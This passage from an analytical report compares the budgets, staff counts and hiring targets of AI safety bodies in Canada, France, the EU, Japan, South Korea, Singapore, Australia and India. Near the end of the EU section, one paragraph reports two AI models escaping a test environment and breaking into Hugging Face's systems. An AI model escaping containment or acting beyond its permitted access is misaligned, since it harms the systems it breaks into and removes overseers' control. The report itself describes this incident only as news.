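| November 2025 | Two research networks | About C$1.4m |
| February 2026 | Four projects in the UK-led Alignment Project | C$1m |
| March 2026 | Projects on social and technical problems in AI safety | Over C$1m |
| **Total** | | **Over C$4.4m** |

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had awarded roughly 16 per cent of its C$27 million. Whether that is late depends on when the five years began. Two-fifths of the time had passed if the money covers the five financial years from April 2024, but only about a quarter if CIFAR's five years began in early 2025.

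The awards also overstate CIFAR's spending in one way and understate it in another. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each of the four Alignment Project teams will receive up to C$165,000 a year. At that rate C$1 million lasts about a year and a half, so CIFAR will pay out some of it well after the award. But the awards exclude the cost of running the programme, which CIFAR also has to pay.

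If Britain's total for the Alignment Project includes partners' contributions, adding British and Canadian spending together counts the million from Canada's February award twice.

Much of the research in CIFAR's programme has little in common with the UK institute's tests of unreleased models. Lowey reports that the programme would concentrate at first on known and emerging risks, not on the possibility that far more intelligent systems might threaten human survival. The projects include a system that helps civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, work on the risks of companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability of 11 leading models. Davidson counts more than 55 experts in the programme, but they are researchers from many disciplines, not employees of the Canadian institute, and counting them as staff would make it look several times larger than it probably is.

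### Where Canada's actual spending would appear

Canadian departments publish their planned spending and staff in a Departmental Plan before each financial year, and the actual figures in a Departmental Results Report afterwards. An official yearly figure for the institute would come from ISED's plans and reports. But both documents group activities into broad programmes, and ISED spends billions of dollars a year, so a C$10 million programme can easily be included in a larger line and not shown separately, as the UK institute's money is in DSIT's accounts.

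Payments to CIFAR should be easier to trace, because Canada's Public Accounts list the organisations that receive federal grants and contributions. But CIFAR also coordinates the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a much larger programme that dates from 2017, so a single total for CIFAR would combine that programme's money with the safety institute's. The National Research Council's part of the work is the hardest to isolate, because its scientists may divide their time between the institute's projects and others.

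Canada's promise is modest but unusually easy to check, because it has a sum, a period and a named recipient for more than half the money. It can first be properly judged in 2029, when the five years end. A low figure for a single year before then would be weak evidence that Canada will fall short.

### France: four existing bodies under one name

France's institute, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025) lists its four members: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; PEReN, a government unit of data specialists that helps regulators examine online platforms; and LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory.

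The French government made no measurable promise for INESIA. Its *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press pack for a ministers' meeting on AI, presents INESIA as a way for France to equip itself with the resources it needs to create trust, but commits to no particular sum. In 2024, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, listed an earlier French AI evaluation centre under Inria and LNE and gave its funding as "unclear".

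INESIA reportedly has no separate legal form, so its four members probably employ and pay everyone who works for it. It may still have money of its own, because France could give it posts and a budget line without making it a separate organisation. ANSSI, which is part of a secretariat under the prime minister, has hundreds of staff but no legal existence apart from the state.

France's 2026 budget does not clearly show any new posts for testing AI models. According to the French Senate, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which oversees both ANSSI and INESIA, was due to gain 18 full-time equivalent posts in 2026, while other offices under the prime minister lost 25. Those 18 posts are for the whole secretariat, which also deals with cybersecurity, state secrets and crisis planning, and the total does not show how many, if any, are for AI testing.

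A French audit of the national AI strategy, available from Vie publique, the government's public information service, found that the priorities, budget and timetable of the 2023–2025 phase had changed greatly from the first announcements. The state invested €1.1 billion in that phase. These changes give some reason for caution about French announcements generally. INESIA started without a public budget figure, so its later budgets cannot be compared with an initial one.

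France may still have considerable capacity to test AI. LNE reports more than 15 years of work on measuring AI systems and over 1,500 evaluations, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of that experience predates INESIA, and evaluating an industrial robot takes different skills from testing whether a language model would help somebody build a weapon.

Accurate staff counts for a body like INESIA could vary widely. Suppose each of its four members assigns five people to it, and each person spends a fifth of the working week on it. A press release could report 20 experts, a count in full-time equivalents would give four, and a count of INESIA's own payroll would give zero. It would be more useful to know how many hours each member contributes and which projects it dropped to make room for them. Germany's "virtual" institute, which also draws on existing agencies,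 will raise the same difficulty.

### The EU AI Office's target of 140

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT. The Commission announced it on 24 January 2024 and first planned to staff it with about 100 people. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, used the minutes of a meeting with member states' diplomats to report that the Commission planned to attract 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own staff.

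Four months later the staffing target had risen by 40 per cent. On 29 May 2024 the Commission set out the office's structure, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. The Commission almost certainly did not expect to hire them all in under three weeks, so 140 was probably the planned size of the office once fully staffed.

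The EU AI Office hired slowly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, roughly 61 per cent of the target (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Euronews (2025) reported 100 staff in May 2025 and a plan for 140 full-time posts by the end of the year. By about September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by December, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

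| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Target: more than 140 | None given |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| May 2025 | 100 | None given |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | None given |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety unit, 34 in the compliance unit |

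The figures in the last row come from *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), which attributes them to a Commission official. If the office had hired 35 people in late 2025 and lost nobody, it would have had at least 160 staff, but seven months after that deadline it had 145. Departures may explain part of the difference, since Transformer found at least two people who had left for the UK institute in 2025.

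The office added about 40 people from December 2024 to September 2025, or more than four a month, and about 20 over the next ten months, or two a month. The comparison is rough because "more than 125" could mean 126 or 134, and Voss may have counted differently from the Commission.

The European Commission's main page for the office, *European AI Office*, still listed "more than 125 staff" after a May 2026 update to its text. That figure was outdated, like the UK institute's £66 million, and anyone who relied on it that summer would have undercounted the staff by up to 20 people.

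### How many work on the most advanced models

Only two of the office's six units enforce the rules. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, AI Safety, deals with general-purpose models, especially the most advanced ones. The remaining four work on research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and health. By Soares's figures, those four units and the advisers make up 73 of the 145 staff.

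Counts of the safety unit vary from 36 to over 40. Stan (2026) reported 36 on 28 July in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Soares reported 38 two days later. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The New York Times reported about 40 in September.

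These figures are close enough that they could describe the same team, counted with or without trainees, people on leave or staff about to start. The differences are too small, and the definitions too loose, to show whether the unit grew or shrank in 2026.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 staff for the two enforcement units together, one fewer than Soares. The best figure is therefore 71 or 72 for people who enforce the AI Act, and about 38 for those who concentrate on the safety of general-purpose models. The figure of 145 is not a suitable count of either group.

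### Temporary contracts and the posts for 2027

It is unclear how many of the 145 are on temporary contracts, but nearly all the planned additional staff will be. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that closed on 8 September, estimates about 40 openings during 2027 for contract agents, who are fixed-term employees. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

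If all 40 fixed-term recruits joined and nobody left, the office would have 185 staff, at least 22 per cent of them temporary. In the two enforcement units, at least 40 of the 112 staff, or 36 per cent, would be temporary. These shares would be higher if some present staff are also on fixed terms.

Six years is long compared with the short stays the UK institute expects of some specialists, but one year is not. The extensions are uncertain because, under the call, the jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its budget framework for 2028 to 2034. The Commission "reserves the right to adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" depending on the outcome of the budget negotiations.

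Press reports often left out this condition. Soares included it, writing that the Commission had proposed 38 additional employees for the new enforcement work. A day later, Fortune (2026) described the 38 as if they were already on their way. The 38 proposed employees and the roughly 40 contract jobs are almost certainly the same expansion, so a total of 78 would count it twice.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office had earlier wanted 53 more people to take over enforcement that national authorities would otherwise have done, and to run a scheme in which companies can test AI products under supervision. The 2026 proposal is for 15 fewer. Possible explanations include that the Commission cut the plan or that it intends to move 15 existing staff from other work. Moving staff would strengthen enforcement but add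 nobody to the Commission's payroll.

### Where the AI Office's money comes from

The EU's 2021–2027 budget framework contained no money for the AI Office, because member states agreed on it before the office was proposed. The Commission told diplomats in early 2024 that it was not counting on extra financing and would shift money within the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the funds.

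The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the set-up money for the EU AI Office at €46.5 million, all of it moved from existing budgets. The money therefore came partly from other digital projects and did not add to total EU spending. The think tank expected the office's funding to be stable because EU law requires the office to exist, but could not tell how large that funding would be after the set-up phase.

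Transformer compares the €46.5 million with the £100 million for Britain's taskforce, which it calls more than double. Neither figure has a clear period, and the two bodies had different jobs, so the ratio is a poor guide to what each spends in a year. The office's current yearly cost is unclear. It operates under DG CONNECT's management plan, and the department's budget covers far more than AI.

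A complete figure would also require deciding what to include. Some of the office's units help direct EU support for AI research and adoption. Counting those grants as part of its budget could produce a very large total that has almost nothing to do with testing models. A total limited to the safety unit's salaries, contracts and computing might be comparable with the cost of a national institute. This would be the useful figure, but the Commission has no obvious reason to calculate it.

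### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Staffing became urgent in the summer of 2026 because the office's legal powers expanded. Rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise companies that broke them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, require access to models and evaluate them, order corrections, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

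The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the EU AI Office also enforces the rules on transparency and banned practices for AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models, and it needs staff to read what they send.

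The Commission filled some important vacancies before the deadline. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, a post for which applications had closed in December 2024. It also chose Matthieu Delescluse to lead the safety unit, which had gone a long time without a permanent head, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Sixty independent experts now sit on a scientific panel that advises the office and national authorities, but they are not staff, so adding them to the 145 would be misleading.

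On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Sending a request takes few people, but handling the answers is harder because staff have to check technical claims, decide whether to open an investigation and build a case that would survive a challenge in court.

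### Is the office understaffed?

MEPs and researchers have argued since 2024 that the EU AI Office lacks resources. The MEP Axel Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the AI Act in 2025. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* makes the same argument and cites that figure. In May 2026 five MEPs wrote to the Commission about the office's resources, Stan reports.

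| | Enforcement staff | Share of Pour Demain's 160 | Share of Voss's 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 72 | 45% | 36% |
| With the 38 proposed for 2027 | 110 | 69% | 55% |

The proposed expansion would therefore close less than half of the gap to the lower figure. However, the critics based their numbers on their own judgement of the workload, and they wanted a larger office.

Other critics focus on why hiring is slow. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI specialists earn. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, whereas the UK institute can hire almost any nationality for technical posts. There is also unofficial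 pressure to balance hiring across the 27 EU nationalities.

Several of these critics are connected. Risto Uuk, who criticises the slow hiring in Transformer's article, leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The charity also funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. Uuk writes a widely read newsletter on the AI Act and co-wrote an Oxford comparison of the EU and UK bodies. Voss belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so opposition politics is an unlikely motive for Voss's criticism.

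The Commission has replied to its critics mainly with numbers. When Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen cited a total of more than 140 staff and said that most of the safety unit had a technical background. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT and that companies would soon have to grant access to their models where necessary. The Commission also conceded part of the critics' case by proposing 38 more posts to "efficiently exercise" the new tasks.

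Criticism continued after enforcement began. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported Voss's complaint that enforcement was "not on the level" Voss would like. It also summarised a New York Times investigation that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The New York Times concluded that the incident's legal status was unclear, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An office with 200 staff would have faced the same legal doubt, although it might have reached a view sooner.

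How short of staff the office is depends largely on how many companies it tries to supervise closely. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, so 72 people would average fewer than three per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Concentrating on five would allow about 14 people for each, which sounds workable for reviewing documents but rather few for handling independent testing and a court case at the same time.

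### Why a regulator's headcount is a different measure

The AI Office's safety unit, with about 38 people, is much smaller than the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. Technical headcount is a rough guide to how many models an institute can test and how deeply, because its own researchers design and run the tests.

The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in one respect, because a regulator can make companies do much of the work. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks and to document what they have done, so the office can start from the company's evidence and test only where it has doubts. A voluntary institute has to persuade a company to share its models, and if the company refuses, more staff would help little.

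In another respect, the comparison overstates the office's capacity to test models, because a regulator also needs staff whom a laboratory can largely do without. The call for contract agents covers lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technologists. The recruits will investigate possible breaches, manage case files, track deadlines and deal with national authorities. If half of the 40 new posts went to lawyers and administrators, the office would be better able to impose fines but would gain only 20 people who might test models.

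*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the functions of the EU AI Office and the UK institute. Both develop evaluation methods and watch for new risks, but only the AI Office monitors compliance and investigates breaches. At the time of the comparison, the UK institute had shown it could evaluate models by testing 16. The AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations by March 2025, when it had between 85 and 100 staff.

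The Centre for Future Generations argues that the AI Office is not a safety institute. The Commission designed it to implement the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties only later, when governments were forming a network of safety institutes. The think tank suggests that a separate scientific institution might do the risk research better. If the EU created one, Europe's capacity to test models could grow without any increase in the AI Office's staff.

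## Official records from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India

Japan's prime minister wants the country's institute to have 200 staff, on the British model, but it had 31 in April 2026 and the official roadmap plans for only 100 by March 2029. South Korea's institute has six people who test models. Singapore designated an already funded research centre as its institute. Australia promised A$29.9 million a year and a half after signing up at the Seoul summit, and India set aside about 0.2 per cent of its national AI programme's budget for safety.

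### Japan: from 30 staff towards 200

Japan's institute has its secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Japan AISI's July 2026 presentation, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, lists 12 ministries and agencies and five public research bodies that take part in its work. They can sit on its committees, lend it staff, or let their employees hold a second post there.

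Japan's AI safety institute had 31 staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute that officials presented on 7 April 2026. The headcount is hard to interpret because it includes people from IPA and the research institute RIKEN who also have other jobs. If 12 of the 31 gave the institute half their time, it would have 25 full-time equivalents. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

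On 12 December 2025, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on a draft national AI plan to double the staff. A week later, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for an early increase from 30 to 60, and on the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain, by bringing in people from industry, universities and every ministry. The Cabinet adopted the final plan, Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December.

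The two targets are easy to confuse. Officials have a timetable for the first but not for the second.

| Staff | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | April 2026 | In post, including people with other jobs |
| 60 | By March 2027 | Roadmap |
| 100 | By March 2029 | Roadmap |
| 200 | None given | Prime minister's instruction |

The roadmap adds 40 people in the two years after March 2027. At that pace the institute would reach 200 in about March 2034. The British total that Takaichi wanted to match would be out of date by then, since the Cabinet Office's comparison gives the UK institute a target of 300.

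Little of the promised growth had happened by April 2026. The figure of 31 also appears in an earlier briefing from Japan's Cabinet Office, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, from the first weeks of the year. Officials may have copied it into the April plan, so the plan could omit a few new recruits.

The institute was recruiting researchers and engineers that spring, and from mid-February the Cabinet Office also asked ministries to lend staff. It was arranging 13 secondments, to start between April and about July 2026. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people, 16 short of 60.

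Only three of the 13 secondees, those who will work on AI security and national defence, seem likely to be close to the testing of models. Of the others, three are to help run the organisation, one is to work with institutes abroad, five are to write guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics and finance, and one is to survey how people use and misuse AI. All 13 are due to stay for one to two years. The last should have left by about July 2028, before the deadline for reaching 100, so the institute will have to replace them as well as grow.

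Low pay is another obstacle. The party subcommittee wanted the institute to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, and METI and IPA were revising IPA's pay rules in early 2026 to allow this. It is unclear whether the new rules are in force, or how many people the institute had by December 2026. The deadline to reach 60 staff is almost four months away.

### Japan: 23 times the money, for one year

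Japanese officials attribute two sums to the institute itself, both from supplementary budgets, which the government adds partway through the financial year (April to March). The institute got ¥380 million from the FY2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion from the FY2025 one, about 23 times as much.

The regular budgets are less informative. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, the FY2025 summary of AI spending, lists ¥600 million for all AI safety work, with the institute as the central body. The office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists a new Cabinet Office line in the FY2026 request, apparently of ¥680 million, for making AI agents secure with help from the institute and related bodies. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or buying things.

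| Budget | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 supplementary | ¥380m | The institute |
| FY2025 regular | ¥600m | All AI safety work |
| FY2025 supplementary | ¥8.8bn | Strengthening the institute, including robot safety research elsewhere |
| FY2026 request | About ¥680m | Work on AI agents with the institute and other bodies |

Adding up the table would not give the institute's total funding. The second and fourth rows include money for other organisations, and the fourth is only a request. Part of the ¥8.8 billion goes to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which will study the safety of robots that work alongside people. IPA may also pay some salaries from its general budget.

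The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the ¥8.8 billion to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI would then pass it to IPA as an operating grant. IPA pays companies to do part of the work. The same money could therefore appear in the accounts of two ministries and one agency, and adding the three together would count it three times.

METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (January 2026) describes the work. The ministry wants a guide to the safe use of agents, a tool for checking their particular risks, three data sets for training and testing models, a program that runs the tests, and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The work begins with contract procedures and runs until March 2027, so the institute could not have spent much of this money before spring 2026. The plan does not give a sum, so it is unclear how much of the ¥8.8 billion these projects will use.

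Even if each of 60 employees cost ¥20 million a year, staff would cost ¥1.2 billion, about a seventh of the ¥8.8 billion. The rest would have to go on computing, test equipment, contractors and other research bodies. With 23 times the money and at most twice the staff, the institute will probably spend much of its time managing other people's work.

The Cabinet Office's main criticism of the safety institute is that it depends on others. In the April plan, officials wrote that it had been unable to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and blamed a lack of staff and money. A national research institute created the data sets for making Japanese-language models safer that the safety institute shared with other countries under its own name. NEC and other companies built the tool it published for checking whether a model gives harmful answers. As a result, the safety institute's own output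 was mostly guidance for companies. The new money could pay for proper test facilities, but METI's plan again assigns the data sets and the test program to contractors.

Work was also contracted out under the previous year's smaller budget of ¥380 million. METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025) lists the institute's project as one of seven on AI safety across several ministries. The project was to strengthen ties with foreign institutes, survey their policies and draw common testing methods from the other six projects. Companies chosen by open tender were to do much of the surveying. This was sensible work for that sum, which would not have been enough to build a laboratory.

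No funding is guaranteed to replace the new money when it runs out. The party subcommittee asked the government to give the institute a stable yearly grant from both METI and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office would first have to become jointly responsible for the institute, which requires a change in the law. In April, officials still described this as something to examine by the end of spring. If the institute uses the supplementary budget to hire 30 people, it will face the same problem as the US centre with its expiring loan, unless its regular budget rises in time.

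Japan's regular AI budget is ¥502.7 billion for FY2026, up from ¥196.9 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. But a single new METI project to develop AI models for robots and other machines accounts for ¥387.3 billion, more than the whole increase. It is unclear how much of the rest reaches the institute.

### South Korea: six people who test models

The South Korean institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a much larger state-funded laboratory. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the plan at the close of the Seoul summit (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024), and the institute opened six months later. It hires through ETRI's recruitment site (Korea AI Safety Institute, *AISI Career*), so its vacancies are listed with ETRI's.

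It is unclear how many people the institute had when it opened or how many it planned to hire. On its first day, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* listed a shortage of staff for international work among the drawbacks of making the institute part of ETRI. The same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around the institute. They offered expertise, but their employees are not the institute's staff.

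The only precise staff figure dates from September 2026. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the ruling Democratic Party, found that only six people at the institute carried out technical evaluations, according to Kim Dong-won's ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026). The institute also employs people who work on policy, research and administration, so its total staff is larger.

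The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) soon misleadingly compared South Korea's six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure is the UK institute's whole staff, only about half of whom are technical. The American figure matches the number of new posts in the president's FY2027 budget request, so it may count people the US centre has not yet hired. It could also be a real headcount, since the Japanese Cabinet Office put the centre's staff at about 30 in 2024.

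Counting only technical staff, which is a fairer comparison, the UK institute has at least 17 people for every South Korean evaluator, rather than the 33 implied by the headline. South Korea's institute also has less money and computing power than the British, American and Japanese bodies, according to Edaily.

Six evaluators have nevertheless done some useful work. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, its director, Kim Myung-joo, cited as achievements safety tests of the models in a government programme to build a home-grown foundation model, and checks on AI services before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use. The institute also worked with a research body in Singapore to study how to test AI agents.

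The director expects this work to become more expensive. Testing an agent means watching it use several tools to finish a whole task, many times over, which takes far more computing than checking its answers to a list of questions. The director also thinks the institute cannot do every kind of test itself and that specialist companies should take on some fields. Someone who can judge whether a model helps people make a dangerous chemical may know nothing about whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers.

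The institute has asked the government for a shared test facility, cut off from outside networks, where South Korean companies could test their models safely. Companies do not let the institute test their models merely because it wants to, so the director also wants diplomacy and new rules to secure access before release. Without that access, more evaluators would be of limited use.

The institute also has 80 volunteers, members of the public who report AI errors and risks under a scheme it launched with the science ministry on 12 November 2026. The institute checks their reports and uses them in its research. A headcount that includes the volunteers would overstate the institute's staff.

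### South Korea's budget for 2027

The institute's own yearly budget is unclear, but the science ministry's wider safety spending sets a rough limit. In October 2026 another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, obtained the ministry's plans for 2027. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (Park, 2026) reported that the ministry planned to spend more than ₩6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure and less than ₩30 billion on safety and trust. A second report from Edaily, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026), puts the safety figure at ₩27.4 billion.

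The safety money is 0.3 per cent of the ₩9.43 trillion total. It covers all of the ministry's safety and trust work, so the institute can get only a share of it, though ETRI could add something from its own grant. If six evaluators cost ₩150 million each, the total would be ₩0.9 billion, about 3 per cent of the safety money. The ministry could therefore pay for several times as many evaluators without a larger safety budget if it moved money from other projects under the same heading.

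The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported the next day, in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, that the total for AI was still ₩9.4 trillion. This does not show whether the criticism had any effect, because an extra ₩10 billion would raise the safety money by more than a third but would be too small to appear in the rounded total.

In October, the ministry promised to announce new safety measures in December. If South Korea sets a hiring target, it will most likely appear in those measures. The target would be the country's first staffing promise that anyone could check.

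### Singapore: an existing grant and a new title

The Singaporean institute's funding dates from 2022, when the regulator IMDA and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre was to develop technology that helps people trust digital services, for example by letting organisations analyse data together without revealing it to one another. In May 2024 the government made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute, with the same director and university host.

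Singapore therefore did not pledge the S$50 million for an AI safety institute. If the centre spent the money evenly over five years, it would have used about S$20 million before it got the new title, leaving S$30 million for all its work from then until mid-2027. Some of that would have gone to privacy research that it had already begun. Listing S$50 million as the institute's budget overstates it for this reason alone, and treating the sum as a yearly figure would make the error five times larger.

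It is unclear whether the new role brought any new money. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, but for the country's whole research system. The institute could compete for some of it, but any award would more likely appear as a grant to a university research team than as a budget for the institute.

Staff numbers are just as hard to establish. A university centre typically has a small core team, plus professors who also teach and researchers on contracts tied to single grants. The Japanese Cabinet Office's plan groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea, whose institutes rely on open-source tools and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States built their own testing teams. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, also do much of Singapore's practical work on testing AI products, so a count of the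 university centre's employees would miss the people who do that work.

Singapore, like Germany, has used an existing body to meet the commitment it made in Seoul. It has no staff target, and the 2022 grant was for a different purpose.

### Australia: eighteen months from signature to announcement

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024 and joined the network of institutes without having one of its own. The government announced an institute on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after signing. Japan's institute was already running at the time of the Seoul summit, and South Korea opened its institute six months after it.

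The loose wording at Seoul set no deadline, which allowed the delay. Australia could take part through its national science agency, CSIRO, which already did AI research.

Domestic politics probably explains most of the rest. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, then consulted on them for months. An institute that advises on risks would be set up differently depending on whether a regulator will act on its advice, so it made some sense to settle the law first. A general election followed in May 2025, and a new minister took over the industry department. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws, with the institute as its main new safety body. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, and other countries debated new laws and opened an institute at the same time.

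Australia has promised its institute A$29.9 million. Australian budgets normally set out spending over four years, which would give the institute about A$7.5 million a year. If half of this went on pay and each employee cost A$250,000 a year, the institute could employ about 15 people. The other half would have to cover computing, contractors and any tests the institute commissions from universities or CSIRO.

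The Australian government planned to open the institute in early 2026, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is unclear how many staff the institute has hired since then.

The independent MP Kate Chaney considers the sum too small. On 1 May 2026, shortly before the yearly federal budget, she argued for spending up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the yearly average of the existing promise, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, 2026). She presented it as an investment in a growing industry and called it "a rounding error" in a federal budget of A$735 billion, of which it would be 0.01 per cent. Her argument is that the country can afford the money, which does not show that a new institute could hire fast enough to spend it. At A$250,000 each, a quarter of A$100 million would pay for 100 people.

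The institute's first full financial year began on 1 July 2026, so its first full-year accounts will come after June 2027. Because the institute is part of a department, the department's accounts may not show it separately.

### India: a very small share of a large programme

India's institute works through universities and research institutes under the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to expand computing, data, skills and start-up funding. The Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years. Of this, ₹204.6 million, or 0.2 per cent, is for "Safe and Trusted AI". That averages about ₹41 million a year, less than half a million US dollars.

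The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, almost a year after the Cabinet had set these amounts. Under the announced plan, a central hub would coordinate work at partner institutions. It is unclear whether the announcement included any new money. If it did not, the institute has to share the ₹204.6 million with research projects the mission had already begun to fund, on subjects such as bias in algorithms and ways to make a model forget particular data.

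It is also unclear how much of the safety money the government has released, but the mission as a whole has spent far less than planned. India publishes a budget for each financial year (April to March) and revises it before the year ends.

| Financial year | Original budget for the mission | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | ₹5.5bn | ₹1.7bn |
| 2025–26 | ₹20bn | ₹8bn |
| 2026–27 | ₹10bn | Not yet known |

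The mission's revised budgets for its first two years add up to ₹9.7 billion, about 9 per cent of the five-year total. Even if it spends its whole 2026–27 budget, it will have used 19 per cent of the money in three of its five years. Most of the money is for computing and companies, where large contracts can cause long delays, so the safety projects may have been funded faster. If they were funded at the same pace as the whole mission, they got about ₹19 million in two years.

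There is no sign of a sizeable staff at the hub. Most of the institute's researchers probably work for universities and would be there even without the project money. The mission pays for some of their time, along with students and equipment, so a list of partner institutions is a poor guide to what the government has added.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul, but remains outside the network of institutes. This may be due as much to different priorities as to resources. The briefing that Japanese officials wrote before the summit describes India's AI strategy as focused on social problems in fields such as health care, farming and education.

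### What the five share and where they differ

All five governments placed their institute inside an existing agency, laboratory, university, department or national programme. This saved time and gave a handful of staff access to payroll, buildings and colleagues on the first day. It is also the main reason none of the institutes has a clear yearly account of its own spending.

| | Most specific promise | Money | Staff |
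|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 staff, with no date; 60 by March 2027 | ¥8.8bn in one supplementary budget | 31 in April 2026, some part-time |
| South Korea | Unclear | A share of ₩27.4bn planned for 2027 | Six technical evaluators in September 2026 |
| Singapore | None for the institute itself | S$50m from 2022, for the earlier centre | Unclear |
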